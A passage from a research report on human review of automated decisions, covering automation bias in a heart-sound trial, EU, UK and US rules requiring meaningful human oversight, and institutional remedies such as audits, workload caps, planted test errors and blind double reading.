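The best recent evidence for a psychological limit is a trial in which nobody hurried the participants or penalized them for disagreeing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and let them replay each recording as often as they liked. The paper describes them as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

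The AI's recommendations got worse in steps, from 9 correct in the first ten recordings to 6, 5 and finally none. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as another sign that something had broken. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate in its developers' tests.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
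|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendation correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answer correct | 81% | 58% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last ten, so every correct answer there was an override. The participants rejected about 58 percent of the wrong recommendations. That is close to the 60 percent that careful reviewers caught in the invented example of 100,000 decisions, and far above the 5 percent that token reviewers caught, but they would have scored 50 percent by guessing. At the start, when the AI was good, the participants scored only 81 percent, though they would have scored 90 percent by agreeing with everything.

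Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it should help if people defer because they never form their own view. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that forcing techniques reduced overreliance on AI in an online experiment with 199 people, although participants disliked the versions that worked best.

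The trial showed no benefit from answering first. In the last ten recordings, the participants who answered first scored 52 percent and the others scored 65 percent. With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial is only weak evidence that answering first does harm.

The most troubling result is that participants lost confidence in their first answers, even though the accuracy of those answers did not fall significantly during the trial. They could still hear what they had heard at the start, but by the end some were replacing correct classifications with the AI's wrong ones. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

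A reviewer with time and freedom to disagree can evidently still abandon a correct answer. Rewarding her for accuracy might not change that, because she would sincerely think the AI was more likely to be right.

She would have had good grounds to think so, given what the researchers told her. Suppose a doctor is right 75 percent of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and assumes their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, she should conclude that the AI is right about 89 percent of the time (0.96 × 0.25 / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75)). A doctor who deferred on that basis reasoned well from an outdated figure. An employer who gives reviewers the developer's test result and never updates it puts them in the same position.

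The disagreements could have revealed the failure. On the same assumptions, the doctor and the AI would disagree on about 3 of the first ten recordings and 7 or 8 of the last ten. A person working through one recording at a time may miss this increase, but a hospital that logged doctors' first answers could see it in an afternoon. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor under time pressure, because they can follow many cases at once. Answering first might therefore be worth keeping to help hospitals detect malfunctions, even though it did not help the doctors.

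The trial varied only the order of work and the AI's reliability, not pay, accountability or time, so it can't show whether doctors who stood to gain from accuracy would have resisted the AI's errors better. The AI also failed much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same sequence.

### Causes that the employer controls

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that much of automation bias depends on the employer, although defenders of the psychological explanation sometimes treat it as a fixed human trait. The two legal scholars draw on psychological research that traces the bias to a person's tiredness and temperament, but also to her workload, training, accountability, the design of the screen and the people around her. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita similarly look for causes in the user, the technical design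 and the organization.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the EU's AI Act gives the duty to address automation bias to the wrong party. The Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to enable the people who oversee it to stay aware of the bias. But the provider controls only the system, its screen and its instructions. The deployer, the institution that uses the system, decides how many files each person reviews and what happens to those who disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the Act's general duty to give overseers training, authority and support also obliges deployers to deal with the bias, though that provision does not mention it.

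A claims employee who accepts a wrong refusal may well show automation bias, but the insurer may still have caused it by giving her 200 files to review. In that case, a thin budget or a bad scorecard produces wrong decisions through her bias. An insurer that blames her psychology has explained how the mistake happened but hasn't shown that it was unavoidable.

Laux and Ruschemeier's article collects other people's findings and does not estimate how much of the bias each cause explains. Some of the bias persists even in good conditions, since participants in the heart-sound trial showed it without a backlog. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that efforts to reduce the bias can go too far and lead people to discount good advice. A scorecard that penalized agreement would probably have this effect.

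Over a longer period, an employer can also destroy the skills it later says its staff lack. Mitchell and colleagues warn of this loss, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, and ask employers to rotate overseers and preserve their skills. Without such steps, a bonus paid in the fifth year may come too late to restore the skills of a reviewer who has only clicked through cases since the first.

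### What each side has to concede

Changing people's reasons for paying attention often changed their error rates, although it did not for the airline pilots. Students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy, and people looking for a way out of a maze relied less on bad advice when a right answer paid more. Recruiters worked harder with a worse AI. None of this would happen if automation bias were a fixed limit on people's ability to oversee automated systems. The heart-sound trial itself leaves open that review could be much better than symbolic without being perfect.

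The evidence contradicts the incentive explanation's claim that most errors would disappear if institutions rewarded reviewers properly. Unhurried doctors accepted about four in ten wrong recommendations. The Greek teachers who checked a pupil's mark left roughly half of the error in place, even with the right answers in front of them. Better rewards make people look, but they don't make a faint heart murmur easier to hear or help a reviewer who has been misinformed about the system.

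For the institutions in this report, the first concession matters more. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, too little time to find errors however well they resist automation bias. Incentives and budgets therefore explain why review is symbolic. The limits that psychologists measure, such as automation bias, matter only once a reviewer opens the file, where they help explain why real review catches fewer errors than expected.

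### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied time and rewards independently for working reviewers handling live cases. The laboratory studies used students, mazes or recorded heart sounds, and in the examples from banks and insurers, many things changed at once.

An insurer could run this experiment in its own claims office. It would randomly assign reviewers to four groups, combining either two or fifteen minutes per file with one of two scorecards. The present scorecard mainly checks overrides. The other would check agreements and overrides equally often and penalize wrong agreements as much as wrong overrides. All reviewers would see ordinary files mixed with some that contain planted errors. The insurer would hold back the letters for the planted files and have experts check a sample of the rest.

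The office would then measure both *h* and *f*, the share of correct proposals that reviewers overturn, because a reward that only produced more overrides would raise both. If automation bias sets the limit, *h* should be low in all four groups. If the budget is the problem, *h* should rise with fifteen minutes under either scorecard. If the scorecard is the problem, *h* should rise with the new scorecard even at two minutes. *h* might also rise only for reviewers who had both the extra time and the new scorecard, which would explain why employers who change one thing at a time see little improvement.

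The experiment is affordable. To distinguish a group that catches 40 percent of errors from one that catches 50 percent, the insurer would need about 385 wrong proposals in each. If 5 percent of files contain an error, each group would have to review 7,700 files, which is four weeks' work for 14 reviewers at fifteen minutes a file. The insurer would need more files if reviewers differ greatly from one another. It would need fewer if it planted more errors, but reviewers who see errors often tend to become more alert than they would be in normal work.

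Reviewers who know that someone is testing them may also try harder for a month and then relax. The insurer would have to run the trial long enough for the new scorecard to become routine, and keep planting errors after the researchers had left.

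## Do laws that demand meaningful review change practice?

An insurer has little reason to run such a trial unless someone requires it to. Lawmakers have begun to require human review that is more than a click, and some now list what a reviewer must have. Pessimists expect institutions to respond with more paperwork, and experience with older laws suggests that courts may accept it as compliance.

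### How a symbol becomes compliance

The pessimists draw mostly on Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII of the act bans discrimination at work but does not define it. Edelman asked why so much inequality remained fifty years later, and attributed it partly to what she called legal endogeneity, a process in which organizations come to shape the meaning of the law that governs them.

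Suppose a state requires "meaningful human review" of every refused insurance claim without defining the phrase. The insurer's lawyers and compliance staff have to decide what it means. Because their job is to keep the company out of court, they recommend measures it can document, such as a written policy, a yearly training module and an oversight officer. Other insurers copy them. Managers then fit these measures around their targets, so the training lasts twenty minutes and the reviewers keep their quota of 200 files. A customer who suspects that nobody read his claim finds the policy on the website and gives up, or complains to the oversight officer instead of suing.

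When a customer eventually sues, the insurer's lawyer presents the policy and the training records, the customer's lawyer argues about whether the policy is a good one, and the judge treats its existence as a sign that the review was meaningful. Insurers then know what a court will accept. Decoupling explains how an office keeps its formal rule separate from its daily work. Edelman adds that courts may then adjust the legal rule to fit the office's symbolic compliance.

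Edelman's main example is the grievance procedure, an internal process for employees' complaints. She and two colleagues argued in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999) that personnel professionals promoted these procedures, employers adopted them to cut costs and look compliant, and courts then changed their idea of fairness to include them.

The Supreme Court's rulings on sexual harassment followed a similar course. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the court refused to excuse an employer merely for having a grievance procedure, but suggested that a better procedure might help. Defence lawyers kept raising the point. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the court created a formal defence for employers who took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, if the employee unreasonably failed to use the help offered.

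That defence formally requires a procedure that works, but Edelman claims that judges often don't check. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated, and they were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout.

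This is good evidence about judges but weaker evidence about workplaces. Most disputes end before a judge writes an opinion, and some employers whose procedures impressed a court may have treated people fairly. Inequality at work also has many causes besides lenient judges.

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found the same process in privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance software, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's literature. Some requirements, such as "privacy by design", are so vague that compliance staff can decide what they mean. Others are clear but concern only procedure, and for these a company can buy software that produces the paper trail automatically. Writing more precise rules alone therefore won't solve the problem. An insurer can obey a rule to train every reviewer once a year,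 for example, without changing any of its decisions.

Waldman accepts that many privacy officers work hard to protect customers, and he thinks the process can still be reversed because it is incomplete. His research shows how symbols spread but does not measure how many companies rely on them. His argument also leaves it unclear what a conscientious compliance officer should do when the law is vague and the officer cannot rely on the industry's usual practice.

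### What the newer rules require

Among the newer rules on human review, the EU's AI Act, its Platform Work Directive and several American insurance laws require a person to oversee or make certain decisions. The rules in California and Britain mostly let companies automate. But they define human involvement so that a company cannot avoid other duties by adding a nominal reviewer, which the word "solely" in Article 22 had seemed to allow.

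Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A week before these duties were due to apply in August 2026, an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* leaves the staffing duty unchanged.

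The list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not handling roof claims, so the claims office could ignore both articles. A system already on the market when the duties begin is also exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that buys its software early may therefore delay the duties by years.

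California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision technology in 2025, and companies already using it have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A company is exempt only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the company must tell people about the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is when people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision.

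Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The relevant part has been in force since February 2026. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation and must weigh all the available data. That guidance predates the Act, and the office has been revising it. The Act also lets companies automate most decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided that people can get an explanation, contest the decision and have a human look at it. A British company now gives up less than it used to by admitting that a decision is automated, so it has less reason to present symbolic human review as meaningful.

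The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber that organize work through an app, and gave EU countries until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must also employ enough people to oversee its automated decisions and give them the power to override those decisions. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing so.

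Several American states have tightened the older rule that a doctor must decide whether an insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025, California has required the doctor or other competent health professional making that decision to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and has barred insurers from letting AI make the refusal. Texas has banned software from making such refusals "wholly or partly" since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgment.

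The table compares these rules with the EDPS paper of 2025, which is advice and disclaims any legal interpretation.

| Rule | Time | Information | Competence | Authority | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS paper (advice only) | Enough for the task | Explanations and confidence scores | Training, including on the system's failures | Able to override | No fear of consequences |
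| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Able to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Competence and training | Able to override and stop the system | Not mentioned |
| California, automated decisions | Not mentioned | Must analyse the output and other relevant facts | Must know how to interpret the output | Able to change the decision | Not mentioned |
| UK Act and earlier guidance | Not in the Act | Guidance: all available data | Guidance: competent to disagree | Guidance: authority to disagree | Not in the Act |
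| Platform Work Directive | "Sufficient human resources" | Not specified for overseers | Competence and training | Able to override | No dismissal, discipline or other adverse treatment |
| State insurance laws | Not mentioned | California: the patient's history and circumstances | Licensed clinician | The clinician decides | Not mentioned |

Every rule covers competence and authority, which an employer can supply with a certificate and a job description. Hardly any covers time, which costs the employer the most. The claims employee with 200 files a day could have a training certificate and a working "reject" button and still have two minutes for each file. A court might decide that "necessary support" under the AI Act includes enough time. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities", and an employer would certainly cite it.

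Only one of the binding rules protects reviewers from reprisal, though without that protection their authority to override may mean nothing. The EDPS describes how Polish clerks had the power to change unemployed people's profiles, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. It also describes Australia's Robodebt programme, which sent notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices.

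Reviewers may put their employer's goals first even when nobody threatens them. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. According to the EDPS, they were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to favour the company's interests over fairness. A law that gives such reviewers more authority might not change many decisions.

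### Who can see a breach, and what it costs

A rule about review changes an employer's calculation only if somebody can detect a breach and make it expensive.

| Rule | Who can inspect | Who can complain | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National market surveillance authorities | Anyone, to the authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, automated decisions | State privacy agency and attorney general | The person affected, who cannot sue over a breach of these rules | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
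| UK Act | Information Commissioner | The person affected, who can also sue | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Platform Work Directive | Data protection authorities; workers' representatives receive the company's evaluations | Workers and their representatives | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| State insurance laws | State insurance regulators | Patients, who can also appeal the refusal | Varies by state |

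Where the table gives two amounts for a large company, the higher one applies. These are maximum fines, and the chance of being fined matters as much. In the invented example of 100,000 decisions a month, token review cost $590,000 a month less than careful review, or about $7.1 million a year. Suppose a European lender saves the same amount in euros and has a turnover of €2 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is €60 million. Ignoring refunds and lost customers, token review is cheaper unless the yearly chance of the maximum fine is above about 12 percent. For a lender with a turnover of €400 million, the maximum fine is €15 million and the chance would have to be above about 47 percent.

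Customers can complain under all of these rules, but they cannot see the review. Regulators can demand documents but, as Bauer points out, they mostly see procedure. Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, but the authority can easily confirm only that the company appointed and trained somebody. Under the Commission's stricter draft guidelines, which were open for comment until June 2026, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot in fact overturn its output. Someone would still have to find out whether the reviewer has that power.

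Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a breach would be hard to prove in court. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness is a state of mind. It is rarely possible to prove from one bad decision that bias caused it, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions.

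To show that an overseer missed a mistake, an expert also needs to know what the right decision was, and people may disagree about that. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider of a hiring system promises that it will select women at no less than 80 percent of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The ratio is 75 percent, which breaks the promise, but picking one more woman would have met it, and the employer may reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law relies less on fixed percentages, so a court might use a third standard.

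Reviewers would be the best witnesses to whether review is meaningful, since they know how long they spend on each file and what happened the last time they disagreed with a proposal. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But most reviewers who override a proposal are doing their job rather than reporting a breach, and only the Platform Work Directive expressly protects them for overriding.

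Federal law also generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans cover about two thirds of Americans with insurance through work. A doctor who refuses claims both for those plans and for plans the state can regulate may have to follow the state's rule for only some patients.

### What has changed so far

Most of these rules are too new for anyone to have measured a change in practice. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply until the end of 2027, so no authority has been able to enforce them. California's deadline for existing users is January 2027, the platform rules depend on new national laws, and Britain's rules have been in force for less than a year.

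Early signs from companies preparing for the AI Act fit Edelman's account. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that, when asked to document human oversight, teams "point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough", though this is one practitioner's impression. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says how to comply with the oversight requirement or how to enforce it. The complaint about compliance is fair, but the Act does set out authorities and fines for enforcement.

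Technical standards are supposed to specify how providers can comply with Article 14, and they could lead courts to defer to providers' measures from the start. If a provider follows an official EU standard covering Article 14, its system will be legally presumed to comply. If the standard requires a warning about automation bias in the manual, including the warning will count as compliance whether or not anybody reads it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met by such a warning. They want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and they argue that courts should ask whether a measure reduced the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

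The older rules have a longer record, and it is mixed. In 2022, when many states already allowed only doctors to refuse coverage on medical grounds, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. The newer state laws require more, but they don't make insurers publish how long doctors take, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether reviews have become longer. At an average of two minutes each, the 300,000 refusals that took Cigna's doctors 100 hours would have taken 10,000, and the company would have needed to pay for that time. An increase in the hours insurers pay doctors for reviews would therefore be a better sign of change than a new policy.

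European authorities have enforced Article 22 against companies that manage workers through an app. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million in 2021, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a human to review automated decisions or to contest them. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for similar and other failures, in a case that concerned more than 35,000 couriers. The fines show that an authority can detect such breaches when it investigates, but the second suggests that the first did not change Foodinho's practices enough.

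### Duties that leave a record

Optimists answer that a law can work slowly, through the records it makes companies keep. Internal records exposed the practices at Cigna, naviHealth and U.S. Bank, though the companies didn't keep them for that purpose. If the law requires a log, a company can't protect itself by not keeping one, because the missing log is itself a breach.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months. People who receive certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. California companies must assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions and keep the assessment for at least five years. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years and share the results with workers' representatives.

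Six months is a short time to keep logs for this purpose. ProPublica reported in March 2023 on refusals that Cigna's doctors had signed the year before, and the court case will not reach trial until late 2027. A deployer that deleted its logs after the minimum period would have had none left to show the reporters or the judge, unless another law or a pending lawsuit required it to keep them.

Edelman's research also shows that records can help the company. The insurer can cite a training certificate in court whether its employee spent six seconds on the file or twenty minutes. The time stamp on each decision, the number of files in her queue and the result of a test with planted errors could all count against the insurer. A reviewer can manipulate even these, for example by leaving a file open for three minutes while she does something else, but faking them takes more effort than buying a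 training module. None of the binding rules in the tables requires a company to publish how many errors its reviewers catch.

Judges looked beyond the formal presence of human review in the Uber and Cigna cases, which is a fair reason for optimism, but courts may become less sceptical. The Supreme Court was sceptical of grievance procedures when it first considered them in 1986, but it accepted them as part of a defence twelve years later, after most large employers had adopted them. The rulings on human review are early, and companies have hardly begun to show judges their new policies and certificates.

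Whether that happens again may depend on who receives the records. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might become effective and how power affects which ones take hold. Uber's drivers had a union and a campaign group to pay for years of litigation, and the Platform Work Directive now requires the company's evaluations to go to people like them. Under the AI Act, the logs stay with the deployer until an authority or a court asks for them. A rejected job applicant would have to suspect that nobody read his application, then persuade a market surveillance authority to look before the employer deleted the log.

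## Which changes to incentives inside an institution work?

An employer can change what happens to reviewers who agree with mistakes without a new law. Airports, breast screening centres and crime laboratories also rely on people to notice something rare among many ordinary cases, and some of them have tested those people for years. Their experience gives some idea of which remedies would work for reviewers of automated decisions, and of how managers could make each remedy merely symbolic.

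### Checking agreements as closely as overrides

In the invented claims office, a reviewer had to be 98 percent sure before overriding, but only 51 percent sure once wrong agreements were discovered as often as wrong overrides. Auditors can get most of this benefit by reading a small share of the files. If they read a random 5 percent of her agreements and 5 percent of her overrides, or 50 files in every 1,000, she should override when she is more than about 60 percent sure.

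The share of each kind of decision that auditors read matters more than the number. Suppose a reviewer overrides 10 of 1,000 proposals, and the auditors read five overrides and five agreements. The office can report that it treats both alike, but the auditors have read half of her overrides and about one in 200 of her agreements, so her threshold for overriding stays near 97 percent.

American laboratories already do a similar audit. A Pap test examines a slide of cells from the cervix, and a negative reading normally ends the case, as a confirmed refusal does. Federal rules require laboratories to re-read at least 10 percent of the slides that technicians call negative. In a public comment to a federal advisory committee, Gill (2012) complained that laboratories cannot properly compare one technician's results with the whole laboratory's, and so may discipline people unfairly. This is one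 person's opinion, but a simple calculation supports the concern. Suppose an office re-reads 50 agreements a month from each of 14 equally good reviewers, and on average 2 percent are wrong. In about two months out of three, at least one reviewer will have three or more errors by chance.

Auditors also depend on the audited institution for files. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes an audit of Polish Pap tests from 2010 to 2013. The researchers identified 613 false negatives among tests that preceded a diagnosis of invasive cancer, and mixed in 1,226 random slides so that the experts could not tell them apart. But laboratories refused or could not supply some slides, and the experts received only 431 of the 613. The missing slides did not seem to differ much from the others. An auditor of a claims office could avoid most of this problem by drawing the sample from the log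 himself.

Requiring reasons for agreements as well as overrides removes the extra work of disagreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers of high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words, but do not test the idea. Equal effort barely lowers the reviewer's threshold for disagreeing, so this would do little without an audit. Writing a one-minute sentence for each file would also take more than three hours on a day with 200 files, and reviewers could have software write it. An office could instead require reasons for a random tenth of agreements, and ask for a fact that the proposal does not mention, such as what the photograph of the roof shows.

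### Limiting the number of files

An office can also limit the number of automated decisions by the hours its reviewers work, so that a manager who wants more decisions has to hire more reviewers. American law sets such a limit for Pap tests. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in eight hours, or one every 4.8 minutes, and must record the slides and hours.

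The daily limit on slides loosened when laboratories bought machines that select the parts of a slide to examine. With one system, the technician looks at 22 selected areas. If they all look normal, she can report the test as negative, but if anything looks abnormal, she has to examine the whole slide. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the machines, let laboratories count a slide as half if the technician looked only at the selected areas. The pathologist Elsheikh (2012) pointed out that this made the limit 200 slides a day, or 2.4 minutes each, although the workload studies had counted every slide as one full slide.

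Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three technicians to work faster in stages and found, in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, that accuracy fell significantly above 100 machine-assisted slides a day. Elsheikh later explained that a similar study of three technicians using another machine had agreed. Six people are a small sample, but a CAP Today article describes a plausible mechanism, in which busier technicians order fewer examinations of the whole slide and so find fewer abnormalities. The article argues that the faster pace cancels the accuracy gained from the machine.

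This evidence applies well to the claims office, where confirming a proposal also ends the case and doubting it creates more work. The half-slide rule shows how a cap can stay at 100 on paper while the time for each case halves. A cap could also fail by leaving some decisions unreviewed, as when U.S. Bank limited its alerts to the number its investigators could handle and let the remaining transactions through. A cap therefore has to count every decision that takes effect, reviewed or not.

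Suppose the claims office has 14 reviewers who work seven hours a day. At two minutes a file, they can confirm all 2,800 of the day's refusals, but at fifteen minutes they can review only 392. The insurer would have to hire 86 more people, pay the other 2,408 claims, or tell those customers that software alone had refused them.

Extra time may not be enough if the work is dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses and for borderline cases. An office could have its reviewers work this way, but if the software chooses the doubtful cases, reviewers will never see the errors it makes confidently,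 so some files should be chosen at random.

### Planting known errors

Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors. Some X-ray machines insert a stored picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. A screener who passes every bag can't count on going undetected. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

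Planting errors may also improve detection. People tend to miss things they rarely see, and screeners almost never see a real bomb. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched screens of letters for targets that seldom appeared. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of the other targets that students found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, without more false alarms. The researchers attribute the gain to students expecting more targets, not just to the feedback they received.

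The gain did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When students looked for both a T and an O and every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O. If a claims office planted only misread dates, because they are easy to create, its reviewers might get better at catching those but no better at catching errors about roofs.

Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's images, and the screeners judged 34 percent to be artificial or implausible, such as one showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught all of those and 88 percent of all the images, they would have caught about 82 percent of the realistic ones. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, but they warn that screeners may learn to look for signs of a fake instead of a threat.

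Testing can lapse while the policy stays in force, as it did at some American airports. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that nearly 14 percent of airports had submitted no planted-image results for 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, had switched off the planted-image function on some new machines for an extended period because of software problems. Some airports with older machines did not send in their results by hand, and TSA headquarters had no process for noticing missing results. Some of the airports that submitted nothing had no commercial flights for part of the year, but that did not explain all the gaps.

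Planting errors tests reviewers better on factual mistakes than on questions of discretion, which have no agreed answer. The test cases also need to include sound proposals, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

An office would need about 100 planted errors to estimate one reviewer's detection rate to within 10 percentage points. If 2.5 percent of files contained planted errors, a reviewer with 200 files a day would see 100 of them in a month, but one with 28 files a day would need about seven months. For careful reviewers, who get through fewer files, the office should use this test to judge the whole desk and be slow to punish individuals.

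### Hiding the first answer from the second reader

Many European countries have two people read each mammogram in breast cancer screening. If the second reader can see the first one's decision, she can avoid a dispute by agreeing. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and non-blind second readings for 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for tests, the second disagreed in 38.6 percent of cases if she could not see that decision and 33.0 percent if she could. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, seeing that decision made almost no difference to how often the second disagreed.

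The effect on patients was smaller. After a third reader or a panel had settled disagreements, centres with blind second reading recalled 3.96 percent of women and those without it recalled 4.16 percent. Cancer detection rates did not clearly differ. The researchers did not assign centres at random, and first readers at the blind centres also recalled fewer women, so something other than blinding may explain part of the difference. In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite, where no panel settled disagreements, blind double reading detected 83 percent of cancers and non-blind double reading detected 76 percent.

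More readers cause more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch screenings. Second readers, who did not know the first reader's decision, raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but they also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer, about 6.5 for each additional cancer found. That trade-off may be worthwhile in cancer screening but not in reviewing small insurance claims.

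In the claims office, the software proposes a decision before a person reviews the claim. A blind reviewer would decide the roof claim from the photographs and the policy before seeing the proposal, which takes as long as handling the claim without software. The insurer could afford this only for a random sample of claims, with a third person settling disagreements. The sample would measure the desk's errors, but only errors in the sampled claims would be corrected.

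An office could easily turn blind review into a formality by letting the second reader open the first decision in another window. The English computer system hid the first decision, but a reader could still find it in the paper notes. Cooper and colleagues think readers rarely had time to look.

### Who tests the reviewers, and who pays them

Local managers have little reason to find fault with their own staff. TSA had local officials send people through checkpoints with forbidden items about 6,500 times a year. In 2015, it hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than they had in the local tests. TSA officials suspected that screeners had often recognized the local testers. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers their staff did not know. The gap narrowed after TSA told local directors about the contractor's results and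 kept the contractor on for six more months.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, tests its analysts with cases disguised as real ones. A separate quality division invents cases with false names and real police case numbers, then submits them with fake evidence, such as blood containing a known amount of alcohol. From 2015 to 2018, it submitted 973 cases, and analysts recognized only 51 as tests. The division reports to top management, not to the sections it tests.

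Secrecy matters because, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes, people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. An insurer could invent a claim more easily than Houston can invent a blood sample, so secret testing should transfer well to insurance if someone outside the claims office runs it.

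In these examples, the testers are separate from the people they test, but the examples don't show what happens when the unit that gains from speed no longer controls reviewers' pay and promotion. That change should help in principle, since a claims manager with a backlog could no longer mark down a reviewer who slows her queue. But a separate department can still be underfunded, as at U.S. Bank and TD Bank, which had compliance officers whose budgets remained too small for the work.

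The Houston laboratory has a stronger form of separation. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how it was rebuilt as an independent body after a notorious failure. It now has its own board, although most of its work still comes from the city's police. If an insurer's reviewers reported to a board committee that approved their budget, the claims manager would have less power over them, but the directors would still gain from cheap review.

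Good tests also don't help if nobody acts on the results. GAO found that TSA neither required airports to follow the recommendations from its undercover tests nor tracked whether they did. TSA agreed to start tracking the recommendations, but GAO later concluded that TSA still needed to address the weaknesses its own tests had found.

### Publishing figures and paying for mistakes

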